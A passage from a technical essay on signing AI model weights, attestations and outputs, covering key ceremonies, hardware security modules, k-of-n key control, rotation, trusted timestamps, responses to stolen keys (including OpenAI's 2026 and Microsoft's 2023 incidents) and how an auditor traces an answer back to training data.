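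The reseller may still have legal duties that go well beyond what it knows. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a "provider" includes a company that has an AI system developed and markets it under its own name. If the reseller commissioned the fine-tuning, it could be the provider even though it never handled the weights. It would then have a strong reason to demand signed statements from its suppliers before it signs anything.

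The hospital should also have its own key, which is the easiest to forget. Its staff can check the six outside signatures once, sign the hash of the approved file, and set the machines to run only what the hospital has signed. Without the hospital's key, every machine would have to check all six signatures itself, with its own copy of the rules for each. The hospital can also withdraw a model from its own list of approved models if the reseller is slow to react. This concentrates power in whoever controls the hospital's key, so two people should approve each addition to the list.

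Some signatures may be impossible to get. If the medical software firm refuses to sign a statement describing its data, no other party in the chain can sign one on its behalf. The hospital can still test the model on its own cases and ask the reseller for a contractual promise, but it should record the origin of the training data as unknown.

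## Storing and rotating signing keys

Dividing the keys among the right parties achieves little if one of them keeps its key in an unencrypted file on a laptop. Anyone who copies the file can sign as that party from any computer, and the party has no way to detect the copy. Such a file is easy to create. Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), the documentation for the OMS tool, includes a demonstration that creates a signing key and saves it unencrypted in a file called key.priv.

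### Creating the root key

Sharif wants the provider's root key in a hardware security module (HSM) that meets at least level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the newer version of the US standard for such devices. At that level the device has to react if someone opens its case, typically by erasing its keys. Sharif also calls for "multi-party key ceremonies" but doesn't describe one. A key ceremony is a scripted procedure in which several people watch the HSM create the key, so that nobody can secretly keep a copy. Example Lab's could go like this:

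1. The Lab writes down every command in advance and gives the script to the witnesses, at least one of whom works for another organisation.
2. In a locked room, staff start a computer that has no network connection. The witnesses compare the hashes of its software with those in the script.
3. The HSM generates the root key pair with its own random number generator and exports only the public key. Each witness writes down that key's fingerprint.
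4. Staff bring in the public halves of the lower keys, which other HSMs have already generated. They use the root key to sign a certificate for each one, and nothing else.
5. The witnesses check that each certificate contains the right public key.
6. Staff copy the root key in encrypted form to a second HSM, which the Lab will keep in another city. They give several people the smart cards that unlock the two devices.
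7. The Lab locks both HSMs in safes and publishes the root's fingerprint with the witnesses' signed report.

The fifth step may look like a formality, but a certificate authority (CA) recently got it badly wrong. In October 2026 browsers blocked eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, an Indian CA, because their private keys were weak, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. One key should have been a random 384-bit number and was simply the number four. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a fixed starting point G added to itself d times, where d is the private key:

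```
public key = d × G
```

If d is 4, anyone can find it by trying 1, 2, 3 and 4. According to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), eMudhra said a script error had created the weak keys alongside the intended ones and that it had found no evidence of misuse. If that explanation is right, witnesses who saw the good keys being created could still have missed the fault unless they compared those keys with the certificates. Two of the eight weak keys belonged to code-signing authorities (Kumar, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, 2026). Anyone who worked out either key could have issued a code-signing certificate in Example Lab's name.

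After the ceremony, the Lab takes the root HSM out of its safe only to certify new lower keys. The key that signs releases has to be available more often, so the Lab keeps it in an HSM attached to a separate signing server. Build and training jobs can send hashes to that server but can't log in to it, which keeps the key away from the kind of malicious code that got into TanStack's release job.

The server records who requested each signature and when, which hash it was for, and who approved it. It immediately sends a copy of the record to a system with different administrators. Somebody regularly compares the HSM's own log with the list of published models. If the HSM made thirteen signatures but the Lab released twelve models, somebody has to explain the extra signature.

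### What an HSM can't stop

A hardware security module (HSM) prevents people from copying the key, but it signs whatever an authorised user sends. It typically receives only a hash, and a hash alone doesn't show whether it came from the approved weights or from a version with a backdoor.

The OMS tool can use an HSM through PKCS #11, a standard interface for such devices. The user gives the tool the key's address, and this address can contain the PIN or point to a file that does. An automated release job has nobody to type a PIN, so its operator will be tempted to store the PIN in a file. An intruder who can read that file and reach the HSM can sign an altered model, even though the key never leaves the device.

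The HSM still limits the damage if an intruder uses it to sign but cannot copy the key. The intruder can sign nothing more once the Lab shuts them out, whereas a thief with a copy of the key could use it until everyone stopped trusting it. The HSM's log also shows how many false signatures the Lab needs to find.

Sharif recognises a version of this problem in the keys that sign answers, since anyone with access to the service can get signed outputs. Sharif proposes limiting the rate of requests and tying each answer to its prompt. These remedies are reasonable for a server that signs thousands of answers an hour. A release key might sign only a few times a month, so the Lab can set stricter rules. It can require two people to approve each hash and have the server refuse any request outside a planned release. The approvers should compute the hash themselves from the files that the Lab tested,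 because the hash that the build system shows them might not match those files.

### Requiring k of n holders to agree

Requiring two approvers is an example of k-of-n control, in which any k of n people can act together but fewer than k can't. There are three common ways to enforce it.

The first is to set the HSM so that it uses the key only after k people have inserted their smart cards. The key stays in one device, and the people control access to it.

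The second is to split the key. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The Lab draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it can cross the axis at any value. Real schemes use very large whole numbers, and when recovery requires more than two holders, they use a curve instead of a line. Splitting works well for backups. It is weaker for daily use because someone must reassemble the key on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep the key.

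The third way is the one Sigstore uses for its five root keys, in which every holder has a separate key and the relying party's software counts the signatures. The rules come from The Update Framework (TUF). A TUF root file lists the keys for four jobs and how many of them must sign for each:

- Root keys sign new versions of the root file.
- Targets keys sign the hashes of the files that users should get.
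- Snapshot keys sign a list of the current version of each signed file, so that nobody can mix old and new ones.
- Timestamp keys sign a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest, so that nobody can keep users on an old one for long.

The root file also controls its own replacement. Software that has version v follows this rule:

```
accept version v+1 only if
    enough of the root keys listed in version v have signed it, and
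    enough of the root keys listed in version v+1 have signed it
```

The first condition stops an outsider from replacing the holders. The second shows that the new holders have working keys, so a mistake can't lock everybody out. A computer that has been offline for two years can download each version in turn and follow the chain to the current one.

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised over some period, independently of the others. With 2-of-3 control, an attacker needs any two of the holders or all three:

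```
2 of 3:  3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³                            ≈ 0.7%
3 of 5:  10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵       ≈ 0.12%
```

Holders can also lose their keys. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Holders needed | Attacker can sign | Too many keys lost to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
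| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring everybody to sign is a bad idea for a root key. It makes theft extremely unlikely, but it leaves a nearly one in four chance that the Lab won't be able to use its own key.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence matters more than the exact figure. Five employees of one company have the same bosses, the same office network and the same legal department, and a court can order all of them to sign. If they all use the same model of hardware token, one flaw in it may expose every key. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some event that compromises all five at once. The risk with 3-of-5 control is then

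```
0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%
```

This is almost ten times the earlier figure, and adding more holders of the same kind would hardly reduce it. A better rule is that no employer, country or token maker should account for k or more of the holders. For 3-of-5 control, buying tokens from two makers isn't enough, because one of them would supply at least three of the five tokens.

### Rotation and long-lived evidence

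Regular rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful. If a provider replaces its keys every month and a thief copies one at a random moment, the provider will stop using it about two weeks later on average. Rotation doesn't help if the thief still has access, since they can copy the next key too.

Changing a key also affects other systems. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, part of a guide to protected servers, says that a new model key can change the key's identifier or the rules for releasing it. It tells operators to register the new details and to follow the model provider's policy for retiring old keys, so the provider needs to have such a policy.

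Short-lived keys make old records harder to verify. A hospital may have to show in 2033 which model it was running in 2027, after the signing certificates have expired. Its auditor can't just ignore the expiry dates, because someone who obtained an old key in 2032 could sign a false statement and date it 2027. As Chueayen (2026) explains in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, the signer chooses the date in a receipt. A valid signature therefore doesn't prove that the receipt was signed on that date.

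A trusted timestamp solves this. The Lab signs its list, hashes the signature and sends the hash to an independent timestamping service. The service adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. An auditor can then apply this rule years later:

```
accept the old signature only if
    start of the key's validity ≤ timestamp ≤ end of the key's validity
    and the timestamp is earlier than any known theft of the key
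```

The timestamp must cover the signature. A timestamp on the model's files alone shows that the files existed in 2027, but somebody could still have signed them much later.

Sharif mentions timestamping services in one line, as a defence against providers that falsify times, and doesn't say which attestations need a timestamp. Timestamping weights and training data adds negligible overhead. A provider that signs a million answers a day could put the signatures into a Merkle tree and get a single timestamp for the root. The proof for each answer would need at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

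The timestamping service's key will eventually expire as well. Before that happens, whoever keeps the records should get a new timestamp that covers the signed statement, the signature and the old timestamp. Repeating this every few years can keep the evidence valid indefinitely. The archive also needs the old public key, its chain of certificates and proof that nobody had revoked them at the time of signing. Since the Lab may close or have something to hide, another organisation should keep a copy of the archive.

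### Sharif's 30-day rule

In the March version of Sharif's draft, the provider adds each new key to its key set file (JWKS) before using it. This is sensible because users' software then never encounters an unknown key. The draft recommends keeping the old key in the file for 30 days after rotation, after which the provider moves it to its own archive.

Suppose a provider uses a key throughout January 2027 and removes it from the file on 2 March. A law firm can check an answer from 1 January for 60 days and one from 31 January for 30 days. If a dispute arises in November, the firm has to ask the provider for the key, even though the provider may be the other party.

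Stolen keys leave the file too. The provider removes them immediately and publishes a signed revocation notice at a separate address. Someone who investigates an old answer could therefore find any of the following:

| Key behind the signature | In the key set file? | Revocation notice? | In the provider's archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired under 30 days ago | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Retired over 30 days ago | No | No | Yes |
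| Revoked after a theft | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Never belonged to the provider | No | No | No |

An auditor who consults only the key set file can't tell the last three cases apart. The revocation notices would also identify the stolen keys if the provider kept the notices online, but the draft doesn't require this. The auditor would still need the provider's archive to distinguish an honestly retired key from a forger's. A provider that regrets an answer could claim the key was never its own, and an honest provider would have trouble proving that it didn't sign a forged answer.

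Sharif's longer procedure for auditors has the same problem, because it starts with the ordinary user's check against the current file. The draft also recommends rejecting answers dated more than about five minutes from the current time. An auditor can allow a wider window but can't find a key the provider has removed from the file.

The grace period also helps anyone who steals a key. The draft has no field for the date the provider stopped using a key, so a user's software will accept a new answer signed with a retired key as long as that key is still in the file. With monthly rotation, a stolen key therefore works for about 45 days on average instead of 15, unless the provider notices the theft.

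The rule would be worse still for keys that sign weights, because people use model files for years. Its wording covers any key that a provider rotates. If a provider applied it to a model key, someone who downloaded the weights two months after a rotation could not find the key to check them.

A provider doesn't need to remove old public keys to save space. A provider that has 500 deployments and rotates each deployment's key monthly creates 60,000 keys in ten years. At 64 bytes each, the public keys take up less than 4 megabytes. The provider could keep the everyday file short and publish a second, permanent list with the start date, end date and status of every key.

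Two small software projects have rules like this. Stella Ops' *key rotation* tells operators to keep the history of their keys and to revoke old keys from a stated date instead of deleting them. Its software checks each signature against the key that was valid at the time of signing. RepoMesh's *Key Lifecycle* also records why a key was withdrawn, such as rotation or a compromise. Keeping old keys without dates is dangerous too. Before RepoMesh added dates, its software accepted signatures made with a stolen key for as long as the key was on the list.

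The stated date has to be the earliest time the key could have been stolen. If a provider uses the date it discovered the theft, everything the thief signed before then will pass verification.

Until providers publish such lists, customers such as the law firm can protect themselves by saving the provider's key set file with each important answer and getting a timestamp for both on the same day.

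### A certificate that lasts fifteen years

Some signers hardly rotate their keys. Notes on the IETF's wiki describe a certificate that NVIDIA uses for the expected firmware values of its ConnectX-7 network card. It is valid for 15 years, from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2039, which is about twelve times the 460 days that the CA/Browser Forum now allows for a code-signing certificate. The Forum's limit doesn't apply because NVIDIA issued the certificate itself.

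A long-lived certificate is practical for hardware because network cards can stay in service for many years, often on closed networks where importing new certificates is a nuisance. But someone who stole this key in 2027 could keep signing false values to match malicious firmware for the next twelve years. Verifiers would be safe only if they checked for revocation, which they can do at the addresses listed in the certificate.

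NVIDIA could get much the same result by signing each set of values under a one-year certificate and adding a timestamp. Verifiers could still accept the values in 2039, but someone who stole the key would have far less time to sign new ones. All the verification software would need to support timestamps, which may be why NVIDIA chose the simpler method.

### When the algorithm has to change

NVIDIA's certificate uses a P-384 elliptic-curve key, and Sharif's draft uses the smaller P-256 for every signature. An HSM would not protect these keys from a quantum computer that could break them, because the attacker would calculate the private key from the public one.

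AI has now given signers another reason to prepare. In their statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to these standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems sooner. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they found the weaknesses.

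On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster and to make sure they can change algorithms again (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Its announcement refers to discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies supported the US government's advice the same day (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*).

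The US agencies, like the two AI companies, haven't named the affected algorithms. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the agencies also haven't said how much weaker the algorithms are or what an attack would cost. Britain's cybersecurity agency still recommends a measured approach for most users, with the most important work finished by the start of 2031. Signers who don't know which keys are in danger can prioritize them by how long others will rely on each key and how hard it is to replace. Root keys and keys built into devices come first on both counts.

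Sharif leaves post-quantum signatures to a future revision, which now looks too slow. P-256 is also losing support on the web. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting website certificates from CAs that use P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired website certificates comes from such a CA, though nearly all will expire before the deadline. The rule doesn't cover private CAs, so a provider could still use Sharif's draft. But neither the two AI companies nor the US agencies have said whether P-256 is among the affected algorithms, and a new standard shouldn't depend on whether it is.

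A better format makes the algorithm replaceable. In Chueayen's receipts, a version number identifies the whole set of algorithms, and software that doesn't support that version must reject the receipt. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another individual draft, also has a signature layer designed to let the algorithm change. Sharif's attestations already contain a version number that could serve the same purpose.

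A signer should be able to replace its signature algorithm even after moving to a post-quantum one. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. No production system was using HAWK, and NIST's approved standards have had more scrutiny, but signers should be able to replace those too.

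### Post-quantum signatures in tools and hardware

Model-signing tools have been slow to add post-quantum signature algorithms. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool, from October 2025, requires a P-256, P-384 or P-521 key when it signs with an HSM. Sigstore's documentation for it lists no post-quantum option, though later versions may have added one. Stella Ops, however, includes ML-DSA, one of NIST's two approved post-quantum signature standards, among its example key types.

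Example Lab doesn't need to wait for the OMS tool. An OMS signature is a separate file, so the Lab can use other software to make an ML-DSA signature over the same list of hashes and publish both signatures. If buyers require both, a forger has to break two unrelated algorithms. The Lab should sign its training-data statement the same way.

Signature size is a problem only for signed answers. A signature from the middle version of ML-DSA is 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The difference is negligible for a model of many gigabytes. But Sharif puts each answer's signature in an HTTP header, where an ML-DSA signature would need 4,412 characters. Some web servers allow only 4 or 8 kilobytes for all the headers, so providers may have to send the signature another way.

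Old hardware may be a bigger obstacle. Many computers keep keys in a small security chip called a TPM. According to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA. Owners of these computers may have to choose between using an old algorithm with the key in the chip and using a new one with the key on disk. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking the algorithm costs more than that, the key may still be safer in the chip, but nobody has published the cost of exploiting the new weaknesses.

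Anyone buying an HSM now should ask the vendor to demonstrate how to change its algorithms. Hurst gives similar advice about devices that check firmware. If buyers learn before buying that changing the algorithms requires replacing the circuit board, they can still choose another product.

After the Lab creates a post-quantum root key and sends it to buyers, it also has to get them to remove the old root. Hurst warns that an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root exposes everyone who still trusts it, even if they also trust the new one. Before buyers remove the old root, the Lab should get post-quantum timestamps for all the signatures it made under that root, since a timestamp from after the first forgeries can't show which signatures are genuine.

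## Responding to a stolen or exposed key

However carefully Example Lab stores its signing key, it may one day find malware on a machine that could reach it. The Lab then has six things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Decide whether to presume that someone has the key.
2. Stop all new signing with the key and lock the intruder out.
3. Find everything the key has signed, and work out which signatures are the Lab's own.
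4. Publish a revocation that states the date from which nobody should trust the key.
5. Sign the honest releases again with a new key.
6. Tell relying parties what to stop using and what to use instead.

Copying a key leaves no mark on it, so the Lab will seldom have proof either way. It can still compare the costs of being wrong. Let p be the chance that someone copied the key, H the harm that a forged release could do, and C the cost of replacing the key:

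```
presume theft if  p × H > C
```

If a forged release could do $10 million of harm and a new key costs $50,000, the Lab should presume theft whenever the chance of theft is above 0.5%. These figures are invented, but the harm from a forged release is usually so much larger than the cost of a new key that even a small chance of theft justifies replacing the key.

The Lab also has to find out whether the intruder took the key or only got something signed with it. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers altered the software before SolarWinds' own release process signed it, although CoSAI cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys. Replacing the key is not enough after an attack like that, because the same process would sign the next altered version with the new key.

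The kind of issuer determines who can carry out each step:

| Step | Developer-run issuer | CA | Login service | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presume theft | The Lab | The Lab, or the CA if it gets evidence | The Lab or the login provider | The chip maker or any relying party |
| Stop new signing | The Lab, on its own machines only | The Lab, on its own machines only | The Lab or the login provider, by locking the account | Nobody, once the key has left the chip |
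| Find what the key signed | The Lab, from its own records | The Lab, from its own records | Anyone, from the public log | Each relying party, from the reports it kept |
| Publish the revocation | The Lab | The CA | The Lab, as a list of false signatures | The chip maker |
| Re-sign | The Lab | The Lab, once the CA has certified a new key | Rarely necessary | Nobody can redo old reports, but the host can move to another chip |
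| Tell relying parties | The Lab | The Lab, helped by the CA's revocation list | The Lab | The chip maker and the server's operator |

Stopping new signatures is the hardest step. The Lab can switch off its HSM, but a thief with a copy of the key can keep signing on any computer. With a login service, each signature needs a fresh login and a new key, which largely avoids this problem and keeps legitimate signatures valid.

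Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, a CA's 24-hour limit for revoking a certificate also applies when the customer requests revocation in writing. Each CA must publish instructions for reporting a suspected theft and start investigating a report within 24 hours. A developer that runs its own issuer should do the same, so that a buyer who notices a strange signature has someone to tell.

Under the Forum's rules, a CA may give a new certificate to a company that lost control of its key in a documented attack. If the CA knows of two such attacks on the company, it may not issue another unless the maker of the software that relies on the certificates authorises it. This protects buyers from careless signers, but it also gives a company that has already lost one key a reason not to report the next loss.

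### OpenAI's two incidents in 2026

OpenAI had to replace app-signing keys twice in the spring of 2026. The steps it took would be much the same for keys that sign model weights.

On 31 March, one of OpenAI's automated jobs downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The job helped sign OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, and had access to their signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the malware probably failed to take the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate, but that OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway.

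OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, replaced the certificate and released new versions of the apps. It disclosed the exposure on 10 April and scheduled full revocation of the old certificate for 8 May, 38 days after the exposure. It traced the problem to a misconfigured job that identified a component by a movable label instead of the hash of a fixed version, and that had no waiting period for newly published packages.

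The second incident began with the TanStack attack of 11 May, which infected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited amount of "credential material" from source code repositories the two employees could reach. The repositories contained signing certificates for several of OpenAI's products, and OpenAI said its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android "were impacted". It did not say whether the attackers had copied those keys.

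OpenAI isolated the affected computers and accounts, ended login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It then began re-signing all its apps and scheduled the Mac certificate to be revoked on 12 June, 32 days after the attack. It found no misuse of the certificates or unauthorised changes to its published software in either incident.

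After the first incident, OpenAI had begun introducing a waiting period for new packages and better protection for the credentials in its release system, but the two employees' computers did not have the new settings yet. Judging by the version numbers in OpenAI's notices, the Mac certificate exposed in May had replaced the one exposed in March. If OpenAI had kept the matching key only in an HSM, an intruder in the repositories could not have copied it.

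### Why OpenAI could wait

OpenAI could leave the exposed Mac certificates valid for weeks because Apple checks Mac software separately. A developer who distributes an app outside Apple's store signs it and submits it for notarization, in which Apple checks the app and issues a ticket. According to Apple's *Developer ID certificates*, the signature and ticket together let macOS verify that the app is not known malware and that nobody has tampered with it.

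OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarization tickets for software signed with the old certificate. A thief could still have signed a fake ChatGPT app, but macOS would have blocked it unless the user deliberately overrode the protection. Copies of OpenAI's real apps that people had already installed kept working.

Notarization also helped OpenAI check what the key had signed. A thief can sign an app in private, but has to submit it to Apple to get a notarization ticket. OpenAI reviewed all the submissions and found no unexpected ones. The review was especially important after the first incident, because the compromised job also had access to OpenAI's notarization credentials. Until OpenAI and Apple blocked new tickets, a thief might have obtained one for a fake app that Apple didn't recognise as malware.

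Immediate revocation would have disrupted honest users. When a Mac certificate expires, apps the developer signed while it was valid generally keep working. After a revocation, according to Apple, users can no longer install or open apps signed with that certificate. *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer’s Apps* describes a case from August 2020 in which a developer's apps stopped working in this way and macOS warned users that the software "will damage your computer". The developer complained that Apple had given no explanation.

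OpenAI's delay therefore seems reasonable for its Mac apps, especially since it promised to revoke sooner if it saw any misuse. OpenAI told Windows users that they didn't need to do anything, but it didn't explain what would stop someone from signing a fake Windows app with a stolen key.

### A second approver for model weights

Apple can revoke a software developer's signing certificate, but by default nobody has that role for model weights. If Example Lab's buyers accept its key through the OMS tool, anything a thief signs with that key will pass verification until they stop accepting it. In 38 days, a thief could send altered weights to one chosen customer, put them on a mirror site, or publish a "corrected" version of an old model with a date from before the theft. None of these signatures would appear in the Lab's records.

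A model hub could act as the second approver, but the signature checks CoSAI proposes for hubs wouldn't stop someone with a stolen key, because their signature would be valid. The hub would need to ask for something the thief doesn't have, such as confirmation from a second employee through a separate login. Buyers' software would also have to require the hub's signed approval for every model, including copies downloaded from other sites.

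After a theft, the hub would stop approving models signed with the old key. Existing releases would keep their approvals, giving the Lab time to re-sign them. The hub could safely act on a weakly verified request to stop, because a false alarm only delays a release. It should require much stronger proof before resuming, because a thief would also want approvals to resume.

Some buyers can add their own safeguard against a supplier's stolen key. If a hospital's machines run only models on the hospital's own signed list, a thief with the supplier's key would also have to persuade the staff who approve additions to the list before a false model could run.

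If the Lab has no equivalent of Apple, it should revoke the key immediately. This would disrupt its buyers less than it did OpenAI's Mac users, who had to install whole new apps. OMS signatures are detached, so a buyer who already has the weights only needs to download a small new signature file.

The Lab should prepare the new signatures before it announces the revocation, and publish both together. Otherwise, machines that check for revocation whenever they load a model could reject one that hasn't been tampered with. The Lab should also recompute the hashes from a copy the intruder couldn't reach. If it re-signs whatever is on the hub, it may sign the intruder's changes.

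The notice to users must make clear which versions are safe. OpenAI's April and May notices each listed four version numbers, but the April list gave the first versions with the new certificate, and the May list gave the last versions with the old one. Someone who read the May list the same way as the April one would have kept an app that was about to stop working. AppleInsider listed ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.125 among the affected releases, while OpenAI gave 1.2026.118 as the last one with the old certificate. A notice about a model should give the hashes of the safe files and the fingerprint of the new key, in a form that software can read.

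### Sharif's revocation rule

Under Sharif's March draft, users must reject every output signed with a stolen inference key, including genuine outputs, once the provider has removed the key from its key set file and published a revocation notice.

Suppose a server starts using a key on 1 January 2027 and signs 50,000 answers a day. Someone steals the key at the start of 21 January. By then the server has signed

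```
20 days × 50,000 answers = 1,000,000 honest answers
```

The draft's rule invalidates every answer signed with a stolen key, even if the thief forges only one. If a law firm sues over a bad answer, a dishonest provider could falsely claim that someone stole the key, and everyone who follows the draft would have to reject the answer. The draft doesn't require evidence of the theft, which weakens Sharif's argument that a provider can't deny its signed answers.

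Sharif also doesn't specify which key signs the revocation notice. There are several possibilities:

- The stolen key could sign it. A thief could then publish a notice too, and could discredit honest answers by choosing an early date for the theft.
- Any key in the key set file could sign it. An intruder who can edit the file could then add a key and use it to revoke all the others.
- The model key, one tier above, could sign it. Someone who stole only the inference key couldn't forge the notice.

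The model key is the best choice for revoking a stolen inference key. By the same logic, the root key should revoke a stolen model key, although unlocking the root key would take longer. Sharif's rule covers only inference keys, so the draft has no procedure for model or root keys.

No higher key can revoke a stolen root key. The Lab can prepare for this at the key ceremony by signing a revocation notice for the root key and storing the notice separately. It can then publish the notice even if it has lost access to the root key. Buyers still have to get the new root key from a source they trust, such as a contact named in their contract.

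Users may also miss Sharif's notice, because the eight steps for checking an answer don't include visiting the revocation address. They rely instead on the stolen key being removed from the key set file. If their software uses a stored copy of that file, it will keep accepting the key until it fetches a new copy.

### Separating honest signatures from forged ones

A revocation notice is more useful if it includes the date of the theft, because buyers can then keep relying on signatures that a trusted timestamp dates to before the theft. When a certificate authority revokes a certificate because of a stolen key, the CA/Browser Forum's rules require it to set the revocation date based on its own investigation, and to backdate it where appropriate.

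Suppose an intruder copied Example Lab's release key on 10 March 2027 and the Lab found out on 20 March. The Lab revokes the key with effect from 10 March, and buyers' software accepts only signatures with a trusted timestamp from before that date:

| Signed file | Date the signer wrote | Trusted timestamp | Actual signer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 March | 3 March | The Lab | Accepted |
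| Altered copy of A | 2 March | 15 March | The thief | Rejected |
| Another altered copy of A | 2 March | None | The thief | Rejected |
| Model B | 12 March | 12 March | The Lab | Rejected until the Lab re-signs it |
| An older model | 5 February | None | The Lab | Rejected until the Lab re-signs it |

Model B fails because the Lab signed it when the thief also had the key, and the timestamp doesn't show which of them made the signature. With a revocation date of 20 March, the altered copy from 15 March would have passed.

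This method fails when nobody knows the date of the theft. Suppose the Lab finds its key for sale online on 20 March, but its access logs go back only to 18 February and show nothing unusual. If the Lab created the key on 1 July 2026, the thief could have copied it at any time since then. The only safe revocation date is 1 July, which invalidates every signature the key ever made, with or without a timestamp.

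The Lab can recover some of these releases by comparing them with old backups or with copies that a hub received at the time, and signing them again. Answers to users are harder to recover, because the customer may have the only copy and the provider may have a reason to disown it.

OpenAI was in a better position because it knew when the malicious version of Axios had run, and the TanStack packages had appeared on 11 May. Neither group of attackers could have used those packages any earlier, so with trusted timestamps OpenAI could have separated older signatures from any the attackers might have made.

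### Microsoft's stolen key

Microsoft never established such a date for a key that attackers used against its customers in 2023. The key signed the login tokens that let people into their email. Together with a flaw in Microsoft's software, it gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, so its theft was about as serious as that of a root key. The main source is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts.

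Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. A flaw then allowed tokens signed with this consumer key to give access to business and government accounts.

The attackers, whom the Board linked to the Chinese government, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

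The State Department discovered the break-in on 15 June 2023, before Microsoft did. Its staff had written a rule that flagged unusual mailbox access in a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. They contacted Microsoft the next day, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, 40 days after the first known access on 15 May. It also had to clear stored data from other systems so that they would stop accepting the forged tokens.

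Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the attackers had obtained the key, including an attack with a quantum computer and theft by an insider while the key was being created. Nine months later it still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen. In September 2023 it had named a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails, as the most probable source. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't publish a correction until March 2024. The Board objected that customers had needed the truth to judge their own risk, since a company that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't be sure it has fixed the weakness that allowed the theft.

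The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It suggests keeping the most valuable logs for ten years or more, a period that suits model-signing keys better because people use model files for so long. Complete logs give a developer a much better chance of finding the date it needs for a revocation notice.

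After an earlier series of attacks, Google's login system also began recording tokens in a database as it issued them, wherever possible, so that it could recognise a forgery even if the signature was valid. A model developer could keep a similar list of its releases, under a separate key and with separate administrators, and have buyers' software reject any model that isn't on it. Someone who stole only the release key could then sign a false model, but buyers' software would reject it.

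Warnings can also fail to reach people. Some of Microsoft's customers ignored or never saw its notifications, and others took them for spam or phishing. A developer with business customers can name an emergency contact in each contract. But it usually has no contact for people who downloaded open weights, so the only practical way to reach most of them is through software that checks for revocations automatically.

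## What an outside auditor can conclude from the signatures

Even if nobody has stolen any of Example Lab's keys, someone still has to decide how much its valid signatures prove. Suppose the law firm complains about an answer, and a regulator sends an auditor to find out which model produced it and what the Lab trained that model on. Sharif's draft has a nine-step procedure for tracing an answer back to the training data.

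The law firm gives the auditor the answer, the prompt and the signature. The auditor has to get the attestations from the Lab, because the March version of the draft gives web addresses for keys and revocation notices but not for attestations.

### From one answer back to the training data

The auditor first checks the signature on the answer. If it is valid, someone with the inference key signed this exact answer and prompt together, so no reseller has altered either one. The auditor must still rely on the signer's claims about the time, which model wrote the answer, and whether a model wrote it at all, since whoever controls the key can also sign text that an employee typed.

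In steps 2 to 4, the auditor retrieves the deployment attestation, verifies its signature and compares the hash of the weights in the attestation with the one in the signed answer. A match rules out a mix-up between two deployments that run different models. It doesn't show whether the server had those weights in memory, which only the operator knows.

Steps 5 and 6 concern the weights attestation. A valid signature commits the Lab to one hash for this model and one training-data attestation, so it can't quietly replace either later. An auditor with access to the weights can recompute the hash and count the parameters, but still has to take the Lab's word that the attested data produced these weights.

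In steps 7 and 8, the auditor retrieves the training-data attestation and verifies its signature. If the signature is valid, the list of documents has not changed since the Lab signed it, but the list may have been incomplete from the start. In step 9, the auditor checks that each attestation contains the correct hash of the one it refers to.

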